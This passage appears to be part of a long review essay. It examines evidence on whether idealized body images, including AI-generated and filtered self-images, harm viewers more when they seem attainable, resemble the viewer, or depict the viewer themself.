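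The clearest evidence on behavior comes from *Repeated exposure to the thin ideal and implications for the self* (Klesse, Goukens and colleagues, 2012), which reports two week-long weight-loss programs for women. Participants kept a food diary, so they would see anything printed in it several times a day. *Can skinny models undermine your dieting goals* (2013), an NPR story republished by WGBH, describes the first study. Half the women received a diary with a very thin model on the cover and on every page, and the other half received one with a neutral logo. The women with the logo lost weight, while those with the model gained slightly.

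A logo differs from a model in more than thinness, so the second study used the same model in both diaries and altered her in one to look average in weight. The thin version again led to worse results. In both studies, women who saw the thin model considered their goal less attainable and ate more snacks that conflicted with it. The two groups behaved similarly at the start of the program but differed more as it went on, which suggests that seeing the thin model repeatedly weakened women's belief that they could reach their goal. Klesse told NPR that when dieters see the model before and after every meal, "the idea comes up that it is not attainable for me". The same story, also carried by WUTC (2013), quotes the paper's conclusion that repeated exposure "changes the dieter's belief about the very attainability of a thinner self".

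To support this explanation, Klesse and colleagues used mediation analysis, a method that splits an effect into steps. Call a the effect of the thin model on perceived attainability, and b the relationship between attainability and weight loss among women who saw the same diary. The part of the effect that passes through attainability is then:

indirect effect = a × b

If the thin model lowered attainability by 0.8 points on a rating scale (*a*), and each point was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more weight loss (*b*), the indirect effect would be −0.8 × 0.25 = −0.2. (These numbers are invented.) Random assignment of the diaries makes the estimate of *a* trustworthy, but not the estimate of *b*, because women who were already losing weight may have begun to think their goal attainable for that reason. The analysis is therefore consistent with the idea that attainability drives dieting,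 but doesn't prove it. One week is also a short time in which to measure weight loss.

Still, the studies' results are consistent with Lockwood and Kunda's. An ideal that seemed out of reach discouraged people from pursuing it. That was a failure for a weight-loss program, but being discouraged from pursuing thinness could be good for someone with anorexia.

### Harm without a fall in mood

An ideal that seems attainable can make someone feel better about her body and still harm her through what she does afterward. Suppose two women, Ana and Beth, see the same portrait of a dangerously thin woman. Both have a history of disordered eating and start with a body satisfaction of 50 out of 100. Ana thinks she could never look like that. Her score falls to 43 and she feels miserable for the evening, but she eats as she normally does. Beth thinks she could look like that, and her score rises to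 54, but over the following weeks she restricts her food.

Measured on a body satisfaction scale, the picture harms Ana and benefits Beth, but a clinician would be far more worried about Beth. Their average change is −1.5 points, or −0.06 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, so an experiment with equal numbers of people like Ana and Beth would appear to show that the picture has almost no effect.

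Now compare two versions of the portrait. Out of 100 viewers, the less attainable version discourages 80 and inspires 20, and the more attainable version discourages 50 and inspires 50. If everyone reacts as strongly as Ana or Beth, the averages are:

less attainable: (80 × −7 + 20 × 4) / 100 = −4.8 points

more attainable: (50 × −7 + 50 × 4) / 100 = −1.5 points

On this measure the more attainable picture is safer, even though it raised the number of people restricting their food from 20 to 50. A study of mood or body satisfaction could therefore rank the two pictures in the wrong order. The example doesn't show that real viewers behave like Beth.

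Some evidence suggests that ideals that seem attainable might motivate people to lose weight. Gruest and Walter found that fitspiration increased the motivation to diet and exercise, and in the studies by Klesse and colleagues, the women who kept believing they could reach their goal were more successful at losing weight. But in the first experiment by Mills and colleagues, restrained eaters ate more after seeing thin bodies. A viewer who imagines that she is already thin may feel free to relax her control over eating, while one who sees thinness as a goal has a reason to keep trying. Relaxing that control may be dangerous for someone prone to binge eating. A pleasant reaction to a thin model can therefore lead to quite different behavior, and we can't tell which from the change in mood.

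Klesse and colleagues' results also suggest how personalized images might differ from magazine images. With ordinary models, a more extreme body usually looks less attainable. This may limit how far viewers pursue an extreme ideal, because many give up early. An image generator could weaken that limit by putting the viewer's own face on an extreme body, which might make that body seem attainable. This would be the strongest case for the experts' position, but it is still a hypothesis, because the dieting experiments used pictures of strangers. They also enrolled volunteers with ordinary weight-loss goals, and a person with an eating disorder may hold on to a goal that others would abandon.

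The premise that ideals do more harm when they seem attainable is probably wrong as a general rule for mood and body satisfaction, since people more often react less badly to an ideal that seems attainable. The premise is plausible for behavior. A decisive experiment would vary how attainable the same body seemed and then track what people ate over several weeks. But no ethics committee should allow researchers to try to inspire people with anorexia to restrict food, so evidence about these viewers, who matter most, will have to come from less direct methods.

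### What labels reveal about attainability

Studies of warning labels indirectly test whether images do harm because viewers believe they could look like them. If so, telling viewers that a computer made or altered the body should help, because they would know that dieting couldn't give them that body. Some governments require labels on retouched advertising partly for this reason, and researchers have compared labeled and unlabeled pictures in many experiments. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020) pooled such studies in *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* and found that labels did not protect viewers' body image.

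Most of that research concerned retouched photographs. *Filtering Trust* (2026) extended the test to AI-generated images. It randomly assigned 296 women who regularly used social media to two groups. Both groups viewed and rated 10 AI-generated Instagram images of female content creators, but only one group was told about AI's role in making them. All the women completed two measures of body image and one of trust in technology before and after viewing the images.

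Body satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures (p < 0.001), and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.117 on one measure and 0.693 on the other). But trust in technology fell more steeply in the informed group (p = 0.010), so at least some of those women had believed the information enough to think less of the technology.

The experiment had no group that looked at landscapes or at photographs of real women, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the bodies in the pictures, or whether generated influencers are worse than real ones. The women who took part may also have guessed its purpose.

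The lack of a difference in *Filtering Trust* is good evidence that labels don't make such images harmless, but it leaves open whether labels help a little. Suppose the pictures lower satisfaction by 0.25 standard deviations, the groups are equal in size, and each woman's scores before and after correlate at 0.8. An experiment of this size would then have about a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference if labels removed the whole effect, but only about a 40 percent chance if they removed half of it.

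A smaller study adds hardly any evidence. In *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, Kaplan (2025) assigned 125 women to view pictures of celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes or AI-generated travel scenes. The results were not significant. With about 31 women in each group, a simple comparison of two groups needs a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, far more than idealized images normally cause. Kaplan also says the small groups may explain the result.

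*Illegally beautiful* did find some benefit in an experiment with 480 participants, which tested disclosures of image manipulation in influencers' sponsored posts. Both brief and detailed disclosures lowered trust. Participants with less trust in the post thought more about how it was meant to persuade them and compared their bodies less with the influencer's. This is evidence that a label can work by making people suspicious of the seller, which has little to do with attainability. The benefit was also a reduction in comparison, which comes before body dissatisfaction, and a modest reduction could leave satisfaction almost unchanged.

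Attainability may still matter despite the failure of labels. The test assumes that a label makes a picture seem less real, that a less real picture seems less attainable, and that a less attainable picture does less harm. Evidence for the first step is fairly good. *From AI labels to trust* found that people judged generated videos to be less authentic when a label disclosed their origin, although the label did not directly change their trust in the videos or their willingness to share them. But authenticity concerns realism, and a woman may accept that an image is synthetic and still believe that such a body is possible, particularly if she has seen real people who come close to it. *Filtering Trust* measured body image and trust, so it can't show whether the informed women considered the bodies any less attainable.

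The last step is doubtful for the reason Lockwood and Kunda found. If a label makes an ideal seem out of reach, it could discourage viewers who would otherwise have felt inspired. It might comfort others, who decide they needn't measure themselves against an artificial body. These reactions would partly cancel out in the average, and researchers would see no effect even though the label had changed how nearly everyone responded. In the example of Ana and Beth, a label that made Beth respond as Ana does would lower average body satisfaction but might prevent a relapse.

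Labels can also fail for simpler reasons. Viewers may not notice them or may not use them to judge the picture. EIN Presswire's *University study shows how teens react to influencers retouched photos* (2026) reports on a study of 148 Romanian adolescents by Meda Mucundorfeanu and Delia Balaban, in which warning labels did not always help participants spot retouching. Other viewers may already assume that most pictures on Instagram are edited, so they learn nothing new from the label. Viewers may also compare themselves with the picture so quickly that the label comes too late to prevent it. A label that mentions the body could even make viewers look at the body more closely.

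A label on a picture also doesn't change what other people admire. Katy Bruchmann, who leads a social comparison lab at Santa Clara University, told Axios that when very thin celebrities become the ideal because of their status, virtual influencers will emulate them. A viewer can know that such an influencer doesn't exist and still expect classmates, employers or partners to prefer that look. Her distress would then depend on the standard she thinks others hold, and information about how the picture was made would barely reduce it.

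A label is even less useful on a picture that people generate of themselves. Someone who has just asked a generator to make her thinner knows the result is artificial, so if the picture harms her, it does so even though she already has the information a label would provide.

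## Whether the person shown resembles the viewer

The third premise is that an idealized image does more harm when the person in it resembles the viewer. This is about what viewers already are, not what they think they could become, which is attainability. Researchers have tested the premise with pictures of other people, but they have not always meant the same thing by resemblance.

The person shown may resemble the viewer in sex, ethnicity, body or social position (a fellow student rather than a film star, for example), or in something incidental, such as a birthday or home town. An image generator can combine all of these in one invented person, but most experiments varied only one, and a result for one kind of resemblance may not hold for another.

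The effect of resemblance is hard to isolate when comparing bodies, because for most viewers a body like their own is also further from the ideal. Communication Currents describes a study of women who considered their weight normal but wished to be thinner. They were less satisfied with their bodies when they saw thin models and more satisfied when they saw average and plus-size models, who looked closer to their own size. Resemblance may have protected them, or they may just have had less to envy. *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use moderate upward and downward* (Moreno-Padilla, Delgado-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 327 college women also felt better about their bodies after seeing plus-size women than after control images, especially if they often compared themselves with influencers. This suggests that they were comparing themselves with a less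 idealized body, whether or not it resembled theirs. A fair test of resemblance has to keep the body equally ideal and vary the resemblance in some other way.

An experiment on faces varied whether the models shared the viewer's sex. Zell and Balcetis (2012), in *The Influence of Social Comparison on Visual Representation of One's Face*, showed 36 people 20 portraits of attractive models of their own sex, 20 portraits of equally attractive models of the opposite sex, or landscapes. People then rated their own attractiveness and satisfaction from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.2 after same-sex models, 4.9 after opposite-sex models and 5.1 after landscapes.

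Participants also looked in a mirror and chose the picture that matched their face from versions blended with a very attractive or unattractive face. Those who had seen landscapes or the opposite sex chose flattering pictures, which contained an average of 12 to 14 percent of the attractive face. Those who had seen their own sex chose pictures close to the unaltered photograph. Each group had only about 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, but the results suggest that a model has to be relevant in some basic way to affect the viewer. Most body-image experiments show women to women, however, so the usual drop of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations already includes this kind of resemblance. The premise holds only if further resemblance makes the drop larger.

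### Why resemblance might hurt or help

Festinger thought people learn most about themselves by comparing themselves with similar people. A woman who swims twice a week learns much more about her swimming from the times of someone her age at the same pool than from an Olympic champion's.

This theory is about whom people choose to compare themselves with, and an informative comparison need not be painful. Heger and Ehrenberg (2025), in *Beware to compare*, cite the psychologist Abraham Tesser's more direct claim that being outdone is most frustrating when the other person is psychologically close, as when a student on the same course wins a scholarship. But closeness can also make the comparison pleasant. Morina (2021), in *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am*, points out that Tesser also described people basking in the reflected glory of someone else's success. A woman might envy a beautiful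 sister or be proud of her. Thinking of oneself as part of a group may matter too, since *You never compare alone* cites earlier research in which people reacted differently depending on whether they saw themselves as individuals or as group members.

Mussweiler's selective accessibility model usually predicts the opposite. In this model, people first use a few obvious features, such as sex, age or how extreme the person's looks are, to guess whether they are similar to someone. If they guess that they are similar, they recall facts that fit the guess. Those facts then come to mind most easily, so people rely on them when they judge themselves.

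Suppose half the facts a woman knows about her appearance would justify a rating of 70 out of 100, and the other half a rating of 30. If she recalls both kinds equally, she rates herself 50. After looking at a beautiful woman and thinking "we are similar", she might recall three flattering facts for every unflattering one and rate herself 60. If she had thought "we are different", the proportions might be reversed, and she would rate herself 40. The 20-point gap comes entirely from which facts she recalled, since her appearance and the picture are the same in both cases.

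The model gives great weight to the viewer's first guess but does not specify which features will dominate it. A photograph may show someone of the viewer's age and ethnicity with a far thinner body. Under the model, she should feel better if she notices the shared features and worse if she notices the difference in bodies. This makes the model hard to disprove, because a researcher can explain a failed prediction by saying viewers must have noticed the other feature.

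How much the person shown differs from the viewer should also matter. Viewers can plausibly assume at first that they are similar to that person if the difference is moderate, but not if it is extreme. Barker and Imhoff tested this in 2021 with computer-generated faces. When people judged how extraverted a neutral face looked, a slightly more extraverted face beside it raised their rating, but this effect weakened and eventually reversed as the second face became more extreme. The first experiment did not find the same pattern for dominance. Participants judged a stranger's face, not their own, but the result suggests a weakness in research on idealized images. If researchers mostly choose models who look far better than the average viewer, they will mostly find contrast and may miss a milder reaction to someone only a little more attractive.

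### Making people look for similarities

Researchers can test the model by priming, which means using a task to put people in a certain frame of mind before the comparison. In an experiment Mussweiler published in 2001, students listed either similarities or differences between two pictures that had nothing to do with them. They then heard about a student who was settling into university life well or badly, and rated how well they were settling in. Students who had listed similarities rated themselves higher after hearing about the well-adjusted student than after hearing about the badly adjusted one. Those who had listed differences showed the opposite pattern.

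In the meta-analysis by Gerber and colleagues, estimates of the contrast after dissimilarity priming ranged from −0.44 to −0.27, with no sign of publication bias. Similarity priming led to very weak assimilation, whose estimated size depended on the method used to correct for publication bias. Because contrast is the normal reaction, even weak assimilation would be an improvement. Looking for similarities may therefore cancel much of the harm of an upward comparison without making it pleasant.

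But the same meta-analysis, as Morina summarizes it, also found that contrast was strongest when the standard was local or physically present, such as another student in the room rather than the average for a large population. So comparing oneself with people nearby seems to hurt more, while thinking about similarities seems to hurt less. Both can be true, since a person can be near without being similar. A phone image of an ordinary-looking stranger doesn't clearly fit either case, though, and most of this research was not about bodies.

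Heger and Ehrenberg tried the priming method on body image. They randomly assigned 160 women aged 18 to 30 to look for either similarities or differences between two halves of a jungle picture. The women then saw four photographs of either highly or moderately attractive women and rated their own bodies on a scale from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning a more negative view. If the model is right, the women who looked for similarities should have felt better about their bodies after seeing the highly attractive women than after seeing the moderately attractive ones.

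Women who had looked for similarities felt worse after seeing the highly attractive women. Their average score was 29.9, compared with 26.9 after seeing the others, a difference of 3.0 points. Among women who had looked for differences, the scores were 29.9 and 25.8, a difference of 4.1. Overall, the highly attractive women had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the type of priming made no significant difference to it. However, with about 40 women in each of the four groups, the 1.1-point gap between the two effects has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 5 points. The experiment is good evidence that similarity priming did not produce strong assimilation, but the priming could have halved the harm and an experiment this small might not have detected it.

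It is also uncertain whether searching a jungle picture for similarities made anyone feel similar to the women in the photographs. Heger and Ehrenberg checked that participants saw the halves of the picture as intended, but did not check how similar they felt to the women. Mussweiler had told the students to compare themselves with the other student, but Heger and Ehrenberg did not tell participants to compare themselves with the women. They left out this instruction to make the situation closer to everyday life, and acknowledge that doing so might have weakened the process they were testing.

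An earlier experiment shows why the missing check matters. In *Mindset matters*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, Beckerley (2012) primed some students by having them look for similarities or differences between drawings, while others did neither. About 170 of them then watched an eight-minute video of a physically fit student of their own sex introducing themselves to potential dates. Appearance satisfaction rose slightly after similarity priming and fell slightly after dissimilarity priming, as the model predicts, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.22). The two primed groups also gave nearly identical ratings of how similar they felt to the person in the video, 2.46 and 2.48 out of 5. Because the priming had not changed how similar students felt, the result is very weak evidence for or against the model.

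The results from the students who were not primed are more informative. Men felt more similar to the fit man (3.15) than women did to the fit woman (2.48), although the men's body mass index was not significantly closer to that of the person they watched. The men also became more satisfied with their appearance, while the women became less satisfied. This pattern is consistent with Mussweiler, but felt similarity did not significantly predict the change in satisfaction once Beckerley took sex into account. Perceived attainability did, but only barely (p = 0.05). This is weak evidence from about 55 students, but it raises the possibility that people who feel similar to a fit person react well because they think they could look like that too.

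Papies and Nicolaije (2012) ran two studies, with 52 and 99 participants, of how restrained eaters react to slim and plus-size models. Those who felt similar to the model they saw evaluated themselves more positively after seeing a slim model than a plus-size one, while those who felt dissimilar evaluated themselves more positively after seeing a plus-size model. This may help explain why some dieters in earlier experiments felt inspired by thin models and others felt deflated. In the larger study, similarity priming also had a favorable effect, but only in restrained eaters with a relatively high body mass index.

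The results for felt similarity are harder to interpret than those for priming because nobody randomly assigned people to feel similar. Someone who feels similar to a slim model may already be slimmer, more confident or more hopeful about a diet, and any of these could explain why she likes her body more after seeing the picture. The priming result avoids this problem but held only for a subgroup, where chance findings are more likely.

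Resemblance in personality might have the same effect as resemblance in looks. Young, Gabriel and Sechrist (2012), in *The skinny on celebrities*, explain how the model would apply to a thin media figure with whom a viewer feels a one-sided bond. If the viewer thinks the figure has a personality like hers, she starts to look for other similarities, and thoughts of herself as thin come to mind more easily. An invented person who shares the viewer's hobbies and sense of humor could in principle lead her to do the same. As with attainability, feeling good after seeing the picture would not show that it was safe.

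### Peers and celebrities

Much of the evidence cited for the premise compares peers with celebrities or professional models. In an influential early experiment, published in 1983, Cash, Cash and Butters showed 51 college women pictures of unattractive women, attractive women, or attractive women presented as professional models. Participants rated their own attractiveness lower after seeing attractive women presented as ordinary people than after seeing those presented as models. This result closely matches Winecoff and Klyman's argument that many people could dismiss magazine ideals as irrelevant.

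The experiment had about 17 women in each group. With groups that small, a comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is several times the usual effect of idealized images. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the size of any significant difference they find, so the finding is weak evidence until other studies replicate it.

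*Attractive celebrity and peer images on Instagram* (Brown and Tiggemann, 2016) did not find the same difference. The study randomly assigned 138 female students to see celebrities, equally attractive unknown peers, or travel pictures, all from public Instagram profiles. Images of celebrities and peers both increased negative mood and body dissatisfaction compared with travel pictures, and their effects did not differ significantly. With about 46 women per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or more. Like Cohen and Blaszczynski's comparison of Facebook with conventional media, it makes a large difference unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

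The two experiments also measured different things, since rating oneself as less attractive isn't the same as feeling dissatisfied. By 2016, celebrities were posting on the same site as everyone else, so viewers may have found it easier to compare themselves with celebrities than viewers in 1983 did with models.

Brown and Tiggemann found that celebrity images increased body dissatisfaction more in women who were more devoted to celebrities. Under the selective accessibility model, these women should have been less affected if a strong bond with a celebrity led them to look for similarities. But admiring someone doesn't require feeling similar to her, and may even mean seeing her as superior.

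Outside the laboratory, the difference between peers and celebrities also seems to be small. In *Targets of comparison and body image in women's everyday lives*, Fardouly, Pinkus and Vartanian (2021) sent 146 female students a short survey five times a day for five days, asking about their most recent comparison of appearance and how they felt afterwards. On a five-point scale, the women's satisfaction with their appearance was lower after upward comparisons, with someone they thought more attractive, than when they had made no comparison. It was lower by 0.22 points for close friends and relatives, 0.25 for acquaintances, 0.31 for strangers and 0.32 for celebrities and models, and none of these drops differed significantly from the others. The women also thought more about dieting and exercise after upward comparisons, again with no significant difference between targets.

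The estimated gap between celebrities and close peers was 0.10 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.10 to 0.29. Comparisons with close peers could therefore have been up to a third more harmful than comparisons with celebrities, or considerably less harmful. Women rated celebrities' looks as less attainable, and this accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.10 points. The study can't show that the comparisons made women feel worse, because a woman who already feels bad may be more likely to notice attractive people. Most comparisons with peers also took place in person, while all those with celebrities took place through media, and this difference may have affected the gap.

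In their review of earlier work, Fardouly and colleagues list one study that linked body dissatisfaction more strongly to comparisons with peers, two that linked it more strongly to comparisons with models or celebrities, and six that found no difference. One of the two, by Leahey and Crowther (2008), found that women felt better about their appearance after upward comparisons with similar people than after upward comparisons with dissimilar ones. Counting studies this way gives small and large ones the same weight, but if peers were consistently much more harmful, more of the studies should have found a stronger link for peers.

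*Social comparison as a predictor of body dissatisfaction* (Myers and Crowther, 2009), a meta-analysis of 189 effect sizes from 156 studies, points in the same direction. It found that people who compared themselves more with others tended to be less satisfied with their bodies, and that the strength of this relationship did not depend on whom they compared themselves with. The studies differed in many other ways, which could have hidden a modest difference, but this is the broadest test available and it does not support the premise.

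The table shows what each study of resemblance actually varied.

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, Cash and Butters | Whether attractive women appeared as ordinary people or professional models | Lower self-rated attractiveness after ordinary people |
| Brown and Tiggemann | Celebrities or equally attractive unknown peers | No significant difference |
| Fardouly and colleagues | The people women chose to compare themselves with | No significant difference in satisfaction |
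| Heger and Ehrenberg | Searching for similarities or differences | No significant effect on body evaluation |
| Beckerley | Searching for similarities or differences | No significant effect, and no change in felt similarity |
| Papies and Nicolaije | Felt similarity, and searching for similarities | More favorable reactions to slim models when viewers felt similar |

Whether someone is the viewer's peer is a poor measure of resemblance. An unknown student on Instagram may have a different build, ethnicity and background from the viewer, while a celebrity may look very much like her. Peers also affect a viewer in ways unrelated to resemblance. PsyPost's *Peer pressure trumps thin ideals in the media* describes research by Ferguson and colleagues in which peers influenced teenage girls' body dissatisfaction more than television or social media did. But classmates can tease a girl about her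 weight or compete with her for attention, which a picture of a stranger who looks like a classmate cannot do.

The premise therefore has little support for images of other people. Ordinary peers cause about as much dissatisfaction as celebrities, so viewers do not seem to be protected when the person shown is a peer. But the evidence that peers cause more dissatisfaction comes mainly from one small experiment, and the best results on similarity suggest that feeling similar to the person shown can make the reaction milder. An increase of about a third in the harm of each picture is still possible, since it would be hard to detect in studies of this size.

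A better experiment would show every woman the same idealized body and blend the face with either her own or another participant's, lightly enough that she wouldn't recognize herself. Asking how similar to her the person seemed, and how attainable the person's looks seemed, would help separate two perceptions that earlier studies often mixed together. Researchers would need thousands of participants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and recruiting them would be harder than making the pictures, which software can now do cheaply.

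## Comparing oneself with an idealized image of oneself

The fourth premise is that personalized AI-generated images look more like the viewer than media images do and also seem more attainable. The second claim is less certain than the first. It is also unclear whether people feel worse after seeing an idealized image of themselves than after seeing an idealized stranger. Studies of beauty filters, edited selfies and virtual mirrors provide the closest evidence, because the person pictured is the viewer.

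### How a picture can change the ideal self

Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins published in 1987, distinguishes the actual self (the attributes people think they have) from the ideal self (those they would like to have) and the ought self (those they feel they should have). Falling short of the ideal self leads to disappointment and sadness, while falling short of the ought self leads to fear and tension. An AI-generated image that shows a woman as thinner than she is could therefore sadden her if she would simply like to be slim, or frighten her if she is a dancer who thinks her job depends on it.

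Higgins also proposed that a gap hurts more when it is larger and when it comes to mind more easily. An ideal self can be as vague as a wish to be slimmer or have clearer skin. A filter or an image generator turns that wish into a picture with the viewer's own face. Soman and colleagues argue that such a picture can become a new ideal self.

Whether this makes people feel worse depends on what the picture replaces. As a simplification of the theory, treat distress as the size of the gap multiplied by how easily it comes to mind:

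distress = (I − A) × C

*I* is how attractive the viewer would like to be and *A* is how attractive she thinks she is, both out of 100. *C* runs from 0, if she never thinks about the gap, to 1, if she always does. A woman with an *I* of 80, an *A* of 50 and a *C* of 0.2 has a distress of 0.2 × (80 − 50) = 6. If a flattering self-portrait only makes her think about the gap more often, raising *C* to 0.3, her distress rises to 9. But if the portrait makes her look 15 points more attractive than she thinks she is, and it replaces a fashion model as her ideal, the gap shrinks to 15. Her distress then falls to 4.5, even though she thinks about the gap more often.

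An edited picture of oneself can easily set a more modest standard than a model on a billboard. Self-discrepancy theory explains how a personalized image could do more harm than a media ideal, but doesn't predict that it will.

### A slimming filter on one's own face or a stranger's

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz (2025) ran the most direct test so far, an online experiment with 187 American social media users aged 19 to 66, 156 of them women. Using an app, 63 people applied a slimming beauty filter to their own faces. Another 79 watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and 45 applied a filter that only tinted their picture blue. Everyone then answered questions about comparison, their bodies and weight, and body dysmorphic thoughts, which are preoccupations with flaws that other people barely notice. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos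 of others* (Reynolds, 2025) quotes one of the statements they rated: "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier."

People who used the slimming filter compared themselves with their own filtered face more than people who watched the video compared themselves with the person in it. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz call this "social self-comparison". This result supports the experts' claim most clearly, because it compares the effect of a picture of oneself with that of a picture of someone else. However, the two groups answered questions about different comparisons, and people who have just watched their own face become narrower on a screen can hardly avoid noticing the difference. The result also doesn't show that the people who used the filter were harmed more.

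The experiment measured five further outcomes: the gap between people's current and ideal body size, their desire to lose weight, self-objectification, negative attitudes towards fat people, and preference for the filtered picture over their real appearance. Dolan (2025), in *Social self-comparison*, describes the slimming-filter group as worse on all five. Soman and colleagues give more detail, reporting that most of these effects were mediated by either comparison or body dysmorphic thoughts.

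| Outcome | Effect through comparison | Effect through body dysmorphic thoughts | Direct effect of the slimming filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between current and ideal body size | No | Yes | None reported |
| Desire to lose weight | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Self-objectification | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Negative attitudes towards fat people | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Preference for the filtered picture | No | Yes | Yes |

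An effect through a mediator does not guarantee that the groups differed overall. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Suppose the filter raises comparison by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of comparison goes with 0.3 standard deviations more desire to lose weight. The indirect effect is then 0.15 standard deviations. If the flattering picture also cheers people up, and this lowers their desire to lose weight by 0.15, the total effect is zero. The filter group would then want to lose weight as much as everyone else, even though the analysis would correctly find an effect through comparison. None of the published accounts by Dolan, Reynolds or Soman and colleagues gives a total effect in standard deviations. Reynolds reports that filter users had 11 percent stronger anti-fat attitudes, but does not say which group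 they were compared with.

The links between mediators and outcomes are also doubtful here because participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and the questions overlap. A person who says she would be much happier if she looked the way she wished will probably also say she wants to lose weight, whichever filter she used.

The only direct effect, on preference for the filtered picture, is the least surprising result. The slimming group chose between two natural-looking versions of their faces, while the control group chose between their real faces and blue ones. The watchers had no slimmed picture of themselves to choose.

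The effects through body dysmorphic thoughts appeared mainly when the researchers compared the slimming filter with the blue tint, which tests whether an idealized picture of oneself is worse than a plain one. To show that personalization adds harm, a study would have to find that an idealized picture of oneself is worse than an equally idealized picture of somebody else. The evidence for this is much weaker than Reynolds' headline suggests.

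### Problems with the comparison

The experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest difference. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the 63 users and the 79 watchers only if the true difference was at least about 0.47 standard deviations. Between the users and the 45 people in the blue-tint group, the difference had to be about 0.55. Idealized pictures of strangers lower body satisfaction by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If a picture of oneself were a third more harmful, lowering it by 0.4 instead of 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about 9 percent of the time.

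The group sizes are also odd. Randomly assigning 187 people to three equally likely groups would produce sizes as uneven as 63, 79 and 45 only about once in a hundred times. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, but they also excluded participants who used unauthorized filters, as Soman and colleagues note. Only participants who used the app could break that rule, which might be why the watching group was the largest. If some people in the blue-tint group switched to a more flattering filter and were excluded, those who remained may have cared less about their looks. The slimming filter would then seem more harmful than it was. Soman and colleagues found no check that the groups were similar at the start, and they treat the experiment as an initial finding.

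A fourth group that watched a stranger use the blue tint would have helped. Suppose body dysmorphic thoughts average 56 out of 100 after people slim their own face, 52 after they tint it blue, and 52 after they watch a stranger's face become slimmer. If watching a stranger use the blue tint would have produced an average of 46, slimming adds 6 points when the face is a stranger's and only 4 when it is one's own. People who slimmed their own face would then have scored higher than those who watched a stranger's face become slimmer because they were looking at themselves, which people also do in mirrors.

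Using a filter is also more active than watching a video of one, because users hold the phone and see the change follow them as they move their heads. The video also showed the filter at work, so viewers knew it had slimmed the stranger's face, whereas readers seldom see how a magazine altered a photograph. The video is therefore a poor substitute for a mass media ideal, and no group in the experiment saw fashion models or advertising.

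The filter changed only the face, while several of the questions were about the body. *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which photo editing affected dissatisfaction with the face but not with the body. A generator that slims the whole body might affect body dissatisfaction much more. Schroeder told PsyPost that the filter was relatively subtle and that stronger alterations could have different or larger effects.

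### When a flattering picture lifts self-esteem

*Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021) found nearly the opposite in another experiment on filtered faces. Niu told female students at a Chinese college that they would be evaluating a selfie app, and randomly assigned 150 of them to look at themselves through either an iPad's ordinary camera or a popular beauty filter that smoothed the skin, slimmed the face, enlarged the eyes and added makeup. Nobody took or posted a picture. The women saw themselves once during a supposed equipment check and again for 15 seconds, then rated their appearance and mood among distracting questions about the app.

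Women who saw the filtered face had higher appearance self-esteem (p = 0.021) and more positive emotions (p = 0.009). After adjustment for how the women usually felt, the differences are roughly 0.34 and 0.42 standard deviations. They are at least as large as the usual drop in body satisfaction after seeing idealized pictures of strangers, but in the opposite direction. Niu interprets them as assimilation, meaning that the women saw a possible future self and enjoyed the thought.

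Niu also tested whether attainability explained the benefit. Niu expected women to react best if they thought the filter had changed them only a little, because a small improvement should seem easier to attain than a large one. For this analysis Niu added 55 women who had all used the filter. Instead, those who thought it had enhanced them more felt better about their looks and were in a better mood. Believing that people can change their appearance made no difference, but 93 percent of the women in the randomized groups believed this, which left too few others for a fair test. Neither measure covered whether a woman thought she herself could come to look like the picture.

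Niu also measured implicit self-esteem by timing how quickly the women associated themselves with pleasant words. It fell in both groups, and one analysis found a larger fall in the filter group. But that group had started with higher scores, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test. When Niu adjusted the final scores for the starting ones, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.313). These results are too uncertain to count as evidence of hidden harm.

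The benefit is real but may be limited. A woman who has just seen a smoother version of her face may have that version in mind when she rates how she looks "right now". The experiment ended before she next saw an ordinary mirror, when the gap between that version and her own face would be most noticeable.

Ratings of edited pictures are ambiguous in the same way. In *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations*, men and women rated their satisfaction with their edited selfies at 66.1 on average, compared with 54.8 for their unedited ones. The 11-point difference could be a benefit, because people like their edited selfies, but it could equally be the gap that Higgins considered a source of distress, since the unedited selfie is the one that looks like the person.

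Niu's findings and those of Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz can both be right. The two experiments used different filters, and their participants differed in age and country, but the difference in what they measured matters more. Niu asked about mood and satisfaction with one's looks, while Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked about weight and dissatisfaction. Dolan reports that Schroeder had the idea for the research after seeing a TikTok video of a woman who had digitally shrunk her body and called the result her ideal body and motivation to lose weight. A mood questionnaire would probably have recorded the woman's reaction as positive.

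### Editing, posting and virtual mirrors

Outside the laboratory, people choose, adjust and post flattering self-portraits as well as look at them, and each step could affect how they feel. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Posting selfies damages your self-image* (2018), psychologists at York University in Toronto and Flinders University in Adelaide randomly assigned 110 female students to post an untouched selfie, post a retouched one, or do neither. Women who posted selfies felt less confident and less attractive afterwards, even if they had been able to retouch them. Since women also felt worse after posting untouched selfies, the cause may have been the prospect of other people's judgment rather than the contrast with a better-looking self.

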